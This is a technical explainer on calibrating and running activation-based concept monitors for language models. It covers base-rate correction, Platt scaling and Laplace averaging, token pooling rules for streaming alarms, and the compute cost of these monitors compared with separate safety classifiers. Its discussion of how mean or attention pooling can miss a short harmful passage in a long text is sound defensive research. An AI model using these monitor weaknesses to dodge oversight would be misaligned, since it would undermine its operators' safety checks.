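Many concept models are miscalibrated in use because their training data contained too many positives. In logistic regression with an unpenalised offset b, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero at the minimum, so Σ (σ(zᵢ) − yᵢ) = 0. The average score on the training data therefore equals the share of positives there. If a team trains a model on equal numbers of attack requests and harmless ones, its scores average 0.5 on that data, although real traffic might contain one attack in a thousand requests.

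Bayes' rule gives the correction. Write π for the base rate, the share of positives in the population. For an activation h,

P(concept | h) / P(no concept | h) = [ p(h | concept) / p(h | no concept) ] · [ π / (1 − π) ]

The logit of a calibrated model is the logarithm of the left-hand side. The first factor on the right depends only on what positive and negative examples look like, so it stays the same if only their proportions change. Taking logarithms for the training data and for real use, and subtracting, gives

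z(use) = z(training) + log[ π(use) / (1 − π(use)) ] − log[ π(training) / (1 − π(training)) ]

If half the training examples are positive but only one input in 1,000 is positive in use, the last term is log 1 = 0 and the middle term is log(0.001/0.999), or about −6.91. A score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so the corrected logit is about −3.96 and the corrected score is about 0.019.

In balanced data, there are 19 positives for every negative among requests that score 0.95. In real traffic, negatives are 999 times as common as positives, so the ratio becomes 19 to 999 and the corrected score drops to 19/1,018, or about 0.019. A request would need an uncorrected score of 0.999 to reach a corrected score of 0.5.

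A loss that gives positives extra weight has the same effect as balanced data. Suppose the concept is present in a fraction q of the cases with a certain activation, and the loss counts each positive k times. The expected loss for a score p is −k·q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p). Setting its derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = k·q/(1 − q), so the odds are k times too high and the engineer has to subtract log k from the logit. No constant corrects the scores from the losses based on mask overlap that researchers use for images. These losses tend to push scores towards 0 or 1, and the engineer has to correct the scores with a function fitted to labelled data.

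The correction requires an accurate base rate. If the true rate is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, the score in the example should be 0.0019, not 0.019. Estimating the rate requires a labeled random sample of real traffic, and at a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 requests contains only about 10 positives, give or take three. The correction also assumes that positives and negatives each have the same distribution in training as in use. A team that trained on harmless requests chosen for their alarming words can't expect ordinary harmless requests to follow the same distribution.

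### Fitting a correction to held-out labels

Even at the right base rate, a concept model can be overconfident. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits this for the moderately good calibration of some text classifiers. But expected loss is an average over all possible cases, while training minimises the loss on a few hundred examples. With 4,096 weights, the model can separate those examples almost perfectly and give them scores near 0 and 1, which its accuracy on new examples doesn't justify. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found a related problem in large networks, whose calibration got worse even as they made fewer classification errors.

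Platt scaling repairs this with two numbers. The engineer takes labelled examples that the model hasn't seen, computes their logits z, and fits a and c by logistic regression so that

p = σ(a·z + c)

matches the labels. If a = 0.5 and c = −1, a logit of 3 drops from a score of 0.95 to 0.62, and one of 1.5 drops from 0.82 to 0.44. The examples have to be new because the logits of the training examples are too extreme, and fitting to them would suggest that the model needs no correction.

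For a linear concept model, Platt scaling adds no computation at runtime. Since a·z + c = (a·w)·h + (a·b + c), the engineer can store a·w and a·b + c as the new weights and offset. One workable approach for rare concepts is to fit a and c on a balanced held-out set, which has enough positives, then add the base-rate term log[π/(1 − π)] to the offset, and finally check the result on a random sample of real traffic.

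Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T, so it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and c = 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recommends it as the simplest method and often the most effective, but that advice concerns the main output of networks, usually with many classes. In a concept model with one logit, temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct for a wrong base rate. Park and colleagues also found it inadequate for process reward models, which overestimated the chance of success most on hard and unfamiliar problems, so they retrained the models' final layer instead.

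Isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases. It sorts the held-out cases by score and averages neighbouring labels wherever they are out of order. For example, five cases with the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in order of score, get the calibrated scores 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This freedom helps when the relation between score and frequency has an odd shape, but it is also risky, since two cases in the example were enough to produce a score of exactly 1. Isotonic regression can also give different scores the same value, and these ties can change the AUROC slightly.

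The medical study shows how much this matters with limited data. Across 16 combinations of language model and register, the probes' average ECE was 0.341 before correction, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling. The paper attributes isotonic regression's weaker result to overfitting. Even after Platt scaling, the ECE was still above 0.05 in 15 of the 16 combinations.

Beta calibration lies between the two in flexibility. It fits a logistic regression on log p and −log(1 − p), which gives it one more parameter than Platt scaling and lets it treat high and low scores differently. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) applied all three methods to confidence scores computed from a language model's activations, on one task with function calls and one with summaries of scientific papers. The methods lowered the calibration error without making the scores less useful for decisions,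 by the paper's own measure.

Some probes need little correction. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two kinds of linear probe had ECEs between 0.000 and 0.010 on four types of text, compared with 0.002 to 0.033 for RoBERTa, a separate language model fine-tuned for the same task. The comparison was small, and RoBERTa matched or beat the probes on some of the texts. A low ECE is also easier to get on an easy task, because a classifier that is nearly always right can give scores near 0 and 1 and still be well calibrated.

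A low ECE after correction can be misleading, depending on how the researchers split the data. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) studied language models that answer questions about secret words from another model's activations. With a random split into calibration and test cases, all four methods above brought the ECE close to zero for almost every confidence score, even the least informative ones. When the calibration cases covered ten of the words and the test cases covered the other ten, calibration was harder, because some words are more difficult than others. An engineer who wants to know how a monitor will do on new kinds of request should test it on kinds left out of the calibration data.

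The correction also has to apply to the number that triggers the alarm. If a monitor scores a request by its highest token score, calibrating the token scores does not calibrate the request's score. Suppose each of 20 tokens independently has a 5% chance of containing the concept. The highest token score is 0.05, but the chance that at least one token contains the concept is 64%. The engineer should therefore pool the token scores first and then calibrate the result.

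### Training on the Brier score

An engineer can also train the concept model to minimise the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. If the concept is present in a fraction q of cases, the expected squared error of a score p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the error is smallest at p = q. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes less than the cross-entropy does. A score of 0.99 for a negative case gives a loss of 4.6 under the cross-entropy and 0.98 under the Brier score, which can never exceed 1. A few wrong labels therefore have less influence on the weights.

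Radharapu and colleagues used this method on judges, language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Their linear probe takes the activation at the last token and predicts whether the judge's verdict is correct. They trained it on part of PPE, a set of about 23,000 comparisons covering both questions with a right answer and human preferences, and kept the rest for testing. They chose which layer to use on validation data. They also prompted the judge to state its uncertainty before the verdict, so the probe can use that statement as well as any information the judge doesn't state.

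They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with majority voting, in which the judge answers ten times and the winning answer's share of the votes is used as its confidence. The table gives the ECE for one of the judges, Llama 70B.

| Test data | Stated confidence | Majority of ten | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, questions with a right answer | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
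| PPE, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench (not used in training) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (not used in training) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe needs about a tenth of the computation of majority voting, and on the first three sets it is far better calibrated. The results were similar for most of the other judges, but on the human preferences, majority voting was slightly better for the two Qwen judges. For GPT-OSS 20B on the questions with a right answer, the probe had the best Kuiper statistic (0.069, compared with 0.093 for the next best method) but a worse ECE than that method (0.119 compared with 0.098).

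On RewardBench the probe's probabilities were too low. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are more accurate on this easier set, so their usual overconfidence is close to their actual accuracy. They add that low estimates may be preferable where false positives are harmful. But the result also looks like the base-rate problem, with "the verdict is correct" as the concept. If a judge were right 70% of the time in training and 90% of the time in use, the formula above would add 1.35 to the logit and turn a score of 0.7 into 0.9. A shift like this might fix much of the error, though estimating its size requires some labelled cases from the new source.

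These results are stronger evidence for using probes as a source of confidence than for using the Brier loss, because the main comparisons are with other sources of confidence. Minimising squared error does not guarantee calibration. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with ridge regression, a linear model that also minimises squared error, using only 600 training examples. Ridge regression had the higher ECE on all three types of question, and on factual questions its ECE was about twice as high (0.222 compared with 0.104).

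### Averaging over uncertain weights

All the corrections so far depend only on the logit, so two requests with the same logit get the same probability, even if one resembles the training data and the other is unlike anything in it. The Laplace approximation, which Schwalbe and colleagues use for their concept models, can give these two requests different probabilities.

It starts from the fact that many weight vectors fit the training data almost equally well. Instead of relying only on the best one, it describes the plausible ones by a normal distribution centred on the fitted w. The covariance Σ of this distribution comes from the curvature of the total loss at the minimum. For the loss in the previous section, leaving the offset aside,

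Σ⁻¹ = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) hᵢhᵢᵀ + 2nλI

where pᵢ is the score of training example i and I is the identity matrix. Where the loss rises steeply, the data pin the weights down and the variance is small. Where it is nearly flat, many values are plausible and the variance is large.

For a new activation h, the logit now has a mean μ = w·h + b and a variance v = hᵀΣh. The probability should be the average of σ(z) over this distribution. That average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid is close to the cumulative normal curve with the same slope at zero, and for that curve the average is easy to compute. The result is

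p ≈ σ( μ / √(1 + πv/8) )

where π is the number 3.14 and not the base rate. With μ = 3, the score is 0.95 for v = 0, 0.87 for v = 4 and 0.71 for v = 25.

Suppose that one direction of activation space hardly varied in the training data. The loss then barely constrains the weight in that direction, so only the penalty holds it near zero, with a variance of 1/(2nλ). If that variance is 1, moving an activation 5 units in this direction adds 25 to v. The activation's ordinary score barely changes, because the fitted weight is close to zero, but its averaged score falls from 0.95 to 0.71. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for linear regression, where the predictive variance is hᵀΣh plus a constant for noise and no approximation is needed.

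When an activation moves away from the training data along w, the approximation caps the confidence but doesn't bring it down to 0.5, because μ grows along with √v. Multiplying the activation by a very large number brings the score close to σ(μ/√(πv/8)), with μ and v taken before the multiplication and the offset ignored. For μ = 3 and v = 4, this limit is 0.92, whereas the ordinary score would approach 1.

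Averaging also raises low scores. A strange but harmless request with μ = −7 has an ordinary score of 0.0009, but its averaged score is 0.11 when v = 25. For a concept that occurs once in 1,000 requests, this could cause many more alarms about unusual inputs. An operator might want those alarms, but they don't mean that an attack is likely.

Because v differs from case to case, the averaged score isn't an increasing function of the logit. The AUROC can therefore change, but there is little reason to expect it to improve much. Dakhmouche and colleagues fitted Bayesian linear models from each layer of a language model to the next, and used the results to predict whether the language model's answers were correct. On Qwen3-8B, the best version had an AUROC of 0.8291, compared with 0.8289 for a classifier on the plain activations.

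Averaging over weights does not replace a correction on held-out labels either. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used a related method, modeling the small sets of extra weights used to fine-tune a language model with a normal distribution and averaging the predictions. The ECE was between 0.086 and 0.147, and Platt scaling lowered it to between 0.021 and 0.033.

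A concept model on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so its full covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million. Schwalbe and colleagues consider the extra work limited because it involves only one layer, but their body-part models had far fewer inputs than a language model.

### Linear and multilayer probes

A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between the activation and the score, so its decision boundary can curve. Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether this improves or worsens calibration. In both, the concept is "the language model's answer is correct".

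Kale tested five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each probe was trained on 600 examples. Its input was the model's activation, compressed to 128 numbers, at the last token of a prompt asking for the model's confidence. When the probes were applied after the model had answered, logistic regression had an ECE of 0.104 on factual questions, 0.153 on logical ones and 0.224 on mathematical ones. Probes with one hidden layer had higher ECEs of 0.331, 0.451 and 0.481, and adding a second hidden layer made little difference.

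Shi and colleagues wanted to know when to trust a model's answer over that of human raters. They applied a linear probe and a probe with two hidden layers to the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B, and calibrated both with Platt scaling.

| Probe | ECE, raw | ECE, after Platt | Brier, raw | Brier, after Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Multilayer | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

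Here the multilayer probe has the lower ECE and the linear probe the lower Brier score.

Platt scaling can explain only part of the disagreement. Kale's comparison uses raw scores, but the multilayer probe in the second study was slightly ahead even before the correction. The difference between the raw multilayer probes is more informative: their ECE was 0.125 in the second study and 0.33 to 0.48 in Kale's. A classifier that always outputs 0 or 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so it would have to be wrong 48% of the time to reach 0.48. Kale attributes the poor calibration to overfitting on the small training sets, and this explanation fits such a high ECE well. The result is evidence about large probes with little data and no correction, not about multilayer probes in general.

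Scarce training data also worsens the calibration of linear probes, though less. When Kale increased the training set from 25 to 500 examples, the average ECE of the linear probes applied after the answer fell from about 0.25 to 0.17.

The split between ECE and Brier score in the second study has a different cause. By the decomposition above, the Brier score is roughly the sum of a miscalibration term and a term that depends on how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. The average squared gap is at least the square of the ECE, so miscalibration accounts for at least 0.005 of the linear probe's 0.184, leaving at most 0.179 for the separation term. For the multilayer probe to separate the answers equally well, miscalibration would have to account for at least 0.017 of its 0.196. With an ECE of 0.039, that would require a gap of at least 0.44 in some bin. This is possible but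 unlikely, so the linear probe probably separates the answers better, even though its probabilities are less well calibrated.

Shi and colleagues accepted the model's answer only if its calibrated confidence was higher than that of the human raters. On two of the datasets, the multilayer probe's score never exceeded the raters' confidence, so every question went to the humans.

Shi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the ECE after Platt scaling. For the entropy of the model's sampled answers, Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.629 to 0.025, below that of either probe, but the linear probe still had the best Brier score of the six signals they compared. They also combined several datasets before computing the ECE, which lets errors cancel. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size, and a probe gives every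 answer 0.6. The ECE is zero on the combined data but 0.2 on each dataset alone. For confidence signals that don't use activations, Shi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.04 to 0.09 on the combined data and 0.14 to 0.18 within single datasets. They don't report the ECE within single datasets for the probes, so the probes' figures of 0.039 and 0.072 may both be too low for a monitor that handles only one kind of request.

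Neither study gives a reason to abandon the linear model as the default. An engineer comparing the two types should choose by AUROC or Brier score on held-out data, apply Platt scaling to the better model, and compute the ECE separately for each kind of input the monitor will receive.

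## Running concept models while the network computes

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B is writing an answer, and a concept model for attack code reads the 16th of the network's 32 layers. The network writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, the serving software feeds in the latest one, and the layers run in order on an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). When layer 16 finishes, the accelerator's memory holds an activation of 4,096 numbers for that latest token. The concept model computes a logit z by taking the dot product of this activation with w and adding b. A pooling rule then uses z to update a running score for the conversation. If the score exceeds the alarm threshold, the software can discard the next token and end the answer.

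A score above 0.6 means a logit above log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the software can compare each token's logit with that number instead of computing a sigmoid.

### The delay that remains

The network processes all the tokens of a user's request in one pass, which also produces the first token of the answer. A concept model can therefore score the whole request before the user sees any of the answer. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, point out that the software can then stop and return a fixed refusal, or have the main network write one.

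The monitor scores each token of the answer one pass after the network generates it, because the token's own activation is computed only when the token is fed back in. If the software sends each token to the user immediately, the user receives it before the monitor has scored it. Delaying the output by one token prevents this, but a pooling rule that waits for several suspicious tokens adds more lag.

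A monitor that reads a middle layer instead of all of them can raise an alarm earlier, but it saves little time on short requests. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's benchmark, a language model with 3 billion parameters took about 26 milliseconds to process a request and produce one token, so a monitor at the middle layer would save about 13 milliseconds. Servers also process many users' requests in one batch, and stopping one request mid-pass doesn't stop the work on the others. An early layer may also lack the evidence the monitor needs. When Meyoyan and Del Corro let a concept model learn how much weight to give each of 28 layers, it spread the weight for toxic requests over layers 17 to 28.

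Moving activations off the accelerator can take longer than scoring them. At two bytes per number, the activations of all 32 layers for a request of 1,000 tokens take up 262 megabytes. Transferring them at 25 gigabytes per second takes about 10 milliseconds. Only the scores, at a few bytes each, have to leave the accelerator if the dot products run there instead.

A linear concept model on several layers doesn't even need to keep the activations until the last layer has run. Its logit is a sum with one term per layer,

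z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

so the software can add each term to a running total as soon as the layer finishes. The next layer can then overwrite the activation. A classifier with a hidden layer over the joined activations has one running total per hidden unit, which is more to store but follows the same principle.

### Pooling rules

The pooling rule determines how much one suspicious passage counts in a long text. For example, in a text of 1,000 tokens, 10 consecutive tokens somewhere in the middle might have a logit of +5 while the other 990 have a logit of −2. An operator would probably want those 10 tokens to trigger an alarm.

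The simplest rule is the mean of all n logits:

mean = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

Here the mean is (990 × (−2) + 10 × 5)/1,000 = −1.93, which corresponds to a score of 0.13, so the monitor misses the passage. The software can compute the mean as text arrives by storing only a sum and a count, but the running value depends on where the passage is. If the 10 tokens came first, the running mean would be +5 after the tenth token and would raise an alarm, which would not happen if the same tokens came 500 tokens later.

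An exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent tokens more weight:

eₜ = α·zₜ + (1 − α)·eₜ₋₁

Kramár and colleagues start from e₀ = 0, use α = 0.5, and take the highest value the average reaches. In the example, the average settles at −2 before the suspicious passage starts. After k suspicious tokens it is 5 − 7 × 0.5ᵏ, which is 1.5 after the first token, 3.25 after the second and 4.99 after the tenth. The software stores one number per conversation. It doesn't need to store the highest value, because comparing each new average with the threshold has the same effect.

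With α = 0.5, however, the average protects little against a single odd token, since one logit of +5 lifts it to 1.5. A smaller weight smooths more but reacts more slowly. With α = 0.1, the same token lifts the average only to −1.3, but a suspicious passage takes four tokens to bring it above zero.

The maximum does no smoothing:

maximum = max(z₁, …, zₙ)

The maximum token score is 5 in the example, and would still be 5 if only one token were suspicious. It can only rise as a text gets longer. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of a million tokens would almost always cause one.

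Attention weighting lets the concept model learn which tokens should count. It has a vector v that gives each token a value and a vector q that determines its weight:

A = Σ exp(q·yₜ)(v·yₜ) / Σ exp(q·yₜ)

In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, yₜ is the activation transformed by a small neural network, and the concept model adds up the results of several such pairs, called heads. Suppose the values in the example are again −2 and +5, and q·y is 0 for ordinary tokens and 5 for the suspicious ones. Each suspicious token then weighs e⁵ (about 148) times as much as an ordinary one, and the result is 2.20. But if the text had 100,000 tokens, the ordinary ones would outweigh the same 10 suspicious ones, and the result would be −1.90.

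Meyoyan and Del Corro's smaller concept model passes the number that sets each token's weight through the tanh function, which keeps that number between −1 and 1. As a result, no token can weigh more than e² (about 7.4) times as much as another. Even at that limit, the 10 suspicious tokens would bring the result only to −1.51.

The sums in the attention formula seem to require a fresh pass over all earlier tokens whenever one arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that they don't. Let Z be the sum of all weights so far. For a new token with weight e^s and value u, the software computes

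Z(new) = Z + e^s
β = e^s / Z(new)
A(new) = A + β(u − A)

If the first token has s = 0 and value −2, and the second has s = 1 and value 5, then Z grows from 1 to 3.72, β is 0.73, and A rises from −2 to 3.12. The direct formula gives the same result. The software stores two numbers per head, however long the text is. In practice it stores the logarithm of Z instead of Z itself, because e^s can become too large for the number format.

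MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the weighted average in each head by a maximum:

MultiMax = max over t of (v₁·yₜ) + … + max over t of (v_H·yₜ)

Each of the H heads can have its maximum at a different token. If one head's maximum is 3 at token 40 and another's is 1.5 at token 900, their total is 4.5. Harmless text between the two tokens can't lower the total. The software stores one maximum per head. Some of the concept models in the study learn their attention weights in the usual way and use MultiMax only after training.

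A rolling window is a compromise between an average and a maximum. The concept model that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average over every 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. For each of its 10 heads, it has to store the values and weights of the last 10 tokens.

The table shows the results of these rules for the example and for a second text in which only one of the 1,000 tokens has a logit of +5. For moving averages and windows, it shows the highest value reached.

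| Pooling rule | 10 suspicious tokens | 1 suspicious token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.93 | −1.99 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.99 | 1.50 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 2.56 | −1.30 |
| Plain mean over a window of 16 | 2.38 | −1.56 |
| Attention, suspicious tokens weighted 148 times | 2.20 | −1.09 |
| Maximum, or MultiMax with one head | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The window of 16, the slower moving average and this attention rule all flag the passage but not the isolated token when the threshold is zero. Other choices of α or q would give different results, and the best rule depends on whether single odd tokens or short harmful passages are more common in real traffic. Very long inputs are a separate difficulty, and the rules differ widely on them.

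### Training for a running score

For many of the moving-average monitors in use, researchers trained a concept model on the mean and changed the pooling rule afterwards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) build the smoothing into the training. Their system uses a linear concept model that reads every layer to screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

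Each label covers a whole exchange, meaning a request and its answer, but the monitor has to make a decision at every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same 100 harmless tokens before one of them turns harmful. If the loss gives every token its exchange's label, the target score for those 100 tokens is 1 in the harmful exchange and 0 in the other. If the two kinds of exchange are equally common, the best single score for those tokens is 0.5. That is a reasonable forecast of how the exchange will end, but the operator wants to know whether anything harmful has appeared so far.

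Cunningham and colleagues first average the logits over the latest M = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They then compute the cross-entropy at each position and weight it by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s with a full window, and the temperature τ is 1. The loss for the exchange is the sum of wₜ times the cross-entropy at t. Positions with a high smoothed logit dominate this sum. A very large τ would weight all positions equally, and a τ close to zero would leave only the highest.

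Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions with a smoothed logit of −4, followed by 10 with a smoothed logit of +3. The cross-entropy for the label "harmful" is 4.02 at each of the first 100 positions and 0.05 at each of the last 10. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.66, nearly all of it from the harmless beginning, and training would push up the scores there. With the softmax weights, the first 100 positions together get less than 1% of the weight, and the loss is 0.08.

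In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes false alarms. If 100 positions have a smoothed logit of −4 and one has +3, the position at +3 gets 92% of the weight. The loss is then 2.8, compared with 0.05 if all positions were weighted equally. This suits the monitor, because one alarm is enough to block the rest of the answer.

A concept model can't lower its loss on a harmful exchange by scoring every token low, because the weights always add up to 1. If every token had a logit of −4, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02.

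In use, but not in training, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, because it requires storing only one value instead of the last 16 scores. An average with α = 2/17, or about 0.12, has the same mean lag as a window of 16 but gives the newest tokens more weight. For the 10 suspicious tokens above, it peaks at about 3.0, compared with 2.38 for the window, so the two versions need different thresholds.

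When Cunningham and colleagues removed the smoothing or the softmax weights, more attacks got through, and removing both was worse. The loss is less suitable for producing probabilities, because unweighted cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the true frequency, but this is not guaranteed when the weights depend on the scores. An engineer who wants a calibrated probability has to use held-out exchanges to fit a correction to the highest running score of each exchange.

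Reading every layer also makes training harder to organise. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk so that engineers can quickly try different concept models on them, whereas Cunningham and colleagues recommend running the main network again during training. Kramár and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of layers read, because the stored data grow in proportion to it.

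### Counting operations

A linear concept model computes a dot product with d entries and adds an offset, which takes d multiplications and d additions, or 2d operations per token and layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 8,192 operations on one layer and 262,144 on all 32. The main network uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so a network with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token, or 16 billion for 8 billion parameters. This estimate omits operations that grow with the length of the text. Including them would make the concept model's share even smaller.

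Cunningham and colleagues do a similar calculation for a concept model on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, so the concept model needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. They compare this with about 8 billion for Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to serve as a separate classifier.

The assumed dimensions are wrong. A copy of the model's configuration on Hugging Face lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The assumed 46 layers match the older Gemma 2 27B, which has a width of 4,608 according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). With the correct dimensions, the concept model needs about 667,000 operations (2 × 62 × 5,376).

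The conclusion still holds after the correction. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 25.6 billion parameters for the model, plus 1.4 billion in the table that turns tokens into vectors, so processing one token takes about 54 billion operations. The concept model adds about one operation for every 81,000 of the network's, instead of one for every 143,000.

The difference in compute is similar for vision networks. On the ResNet-50 layer with 1,024 channels and 196 cells, a concept model needs 196 × 2 × 1,024, or about 401,000, operations per picture, while ResNet-50 itself needs roughly 8 billion.

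### The cost of calibration

Platt scaling adds one multiplication and one addition per score, or no computation if the engineer has already built them into the weights w and bias b. Otherwise, the engineer can scale only the pooled score, or convert the threshold once and use the unscaled scores.

The Laplace approximation needs the variance v = hᵀΣh as well as the logit. With a full covariance matrix Σ, the product Σh alone takes d² multiplications. At d = 4,096, that is 16.8 million multiplications, and nearly as many additions, for each token and concept. This is thousands of times more work than computing the logit, but still only about 0.2% of the operations of an 8-billion-parameter network, so running one such monitor is practical.

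Memory becomes a problem sooner. At two bytes per entry, one covariance matrix takes 34 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for w. The matrices for a thousand concepts would take 34 gigabytes, about twice as much as the weights of Llama-3.1-8B.

In a vision network, the variance calculation runs at every cell. For the ResNet-50 layer, it takes 196 × 1,024², or about 206 million, multiplications per picture for each concept. That is around 5% of the main network's computation, so a driving monitor with concepts for 10 body parts would add about 50%.

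The engineer can reduce the computation by keeping only the diagonal of Σ. The variance is then a weighted sum of the squared entries of h, which takes about as much computation as the logit but ignores how errors in different weights are related. The engineer can also compute the full variance only for tokens whose logit is close to or above the threshold. An unusual input with a low logit would then keep its ordinary score, so the monitor would fail to flag some of the unfamiliar inputs that the operator chose the Laplace approximation to catch.

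### Measured cost against separate classifiers

Operation counts leave out the time a processor spends moving data and starting new calculations. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured the total time on Llama-3.2-3B, using toxic and harmless requests from ToxicChat, a public dataset of real conversations. All their concept models summarise the tokens within each layer, then combine the layer summaries into one vector for a linear classifier.

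The smallest uses a fixed rule for both steps, taking the mean or maximum of each entry, and adds about 3,000 parameters. A second learns weights for tokens and layers and has about 100,000 parameters. The largest uses self-attention, which lets each token's summary depend on every other token, and has 35 million parameters. The comparison used three separate classifiers, each of which had to read the request before the main network started. The F1 scores are for classifiers trained on ToxicChat.

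| Setup | Time per request | Peak GPU memory | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB | |
| + fixed pooling | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB | 73.5% |
| + learned weights | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB | 80.5% |
| + self-attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB | 84.5% |
| + ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB | 82.2% |
| + WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB | |
| + Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB | |

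The learned weights seem to offer the best tradeoff between delay and accuracy. They add 4.5 milliseconds to each request, compared with 62 for the smallest separate classifier, and their F1 is less than 2 points lower. Self-attention is more accurate than that classifier, but it adds three times as much delay as the learned weights and isn't the kind of linear model that an engineer can fit to a few hundred examples.

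Even fixed pooling made each request 3.2 milliseconds (12%) slower, though it accounts for far less than 12% of the arithmetic. Most of the extra time probably comes from handling the activations of all 28 layers and starting many small calculations on the GPU.

The benchmark exaggerates the concept models' relative overhead because the main network produced only one token per request. For an answer of several hundred tokens, checking the request would take a much smaller share of the total time. But the benchmark also favors the concept models over separate classifiers. Two of the classifiers were larger than the main network, which would be unusual if the main network were a large commercial model. An operator with spare hardware could also run a classifier at the same time as the main network instead of before it, which would avoid some of the delay but not the extra computation. The benchmark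 also ran requests one at a time, while a busy server handles many together.

The accuracy figures depend on the training and test data coming from the same source. After training on WildGuardMix, a broader collection of safety examples, the three concept models had F1 scores of 53.3%, 64.8% and 72.9% on ToxicChat, compared with 70.8% for WildGuard.

### A thousand monitors at once

A service may need to watch for many concepts at once. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) tested up to 1,000 classifiers running alongside Gemma-2-9B, a model with 42 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers. Their own classifiers take sparse autoencoder features as input instead of the raw activation.

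A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that turns an activation into a much longer list of features, here about 16,000, from which it can approximately reconstruct the activation. Only a few features are active for any one token, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as promotional offers. This makes a classifier on features easier to interpret than one on raw activations, whose individual entries rarely mean anything to a person. However, computing all the features takes about 59 million multiplications per token and layer, compared with 3,584 for a linear concept model.

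GateWatch needs only a handful of features. It turns each feature into three yes-or-no questions: is it active at the last token, has it been active anywhere in the text, and has it been active at least twice? It then ranks the questions by how much their answers differ between positive and negative examples, and searches for a small logical rule built from the top-ranked ones. One such rule sorts support tickets between a company's technical and personnel departments, assigning a ticket to personnel if either of two features is active at the last token. An automatically generated description links one of these features to employment discrimination.

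The main version allows at most five logic gates (operations such as "and", "or" and "exactly one of") and uses 3.8 features on average. On 24 classification tasks, including spam, sentiment and paraphrase, its mean accuracy was 80.49%, compared with 81.66% for a linear classifier on all 16,000 features. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better, so the main version may be no less accurate. Allowing up to ten gates raised the mean accuracy to 80.77%.

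But GateWatch could draw on more information than the classifier on all features. It could choose features from any layer and any token, while the classifier had only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David gave GateWatch the same restricted input, its accuracy fell to 74.02%, 7.64 points below the classifier's. Adding the other layers raised it to 78.54%, and adding the other tokens brought it to 80.49%. The near-tie therefore depends on GateWatch's wider access. A full classifier with the same access might be well ahead, but Spanioli and David did not test one.

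GateWatch's relative accuracy also varied by kind of task, which the averages don't show. On 13 tasks that depend on what a text is about, such as detecting spam, GateWatch was 2.6 points more accurate than the classifier that uses all features. On 11 tasks that depend on how parts of a text relate to each other, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was 5.6 points less accurate.

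A logical rule can detect patterns that no linear classifier can, including the exclusive-or pattern in the example of striped animals, but this ability made no visible difference here. Logistic regression and three other standard classifiers, given the same features GateWatch had chosen, had accuracies between 80.39% and 80.61%.

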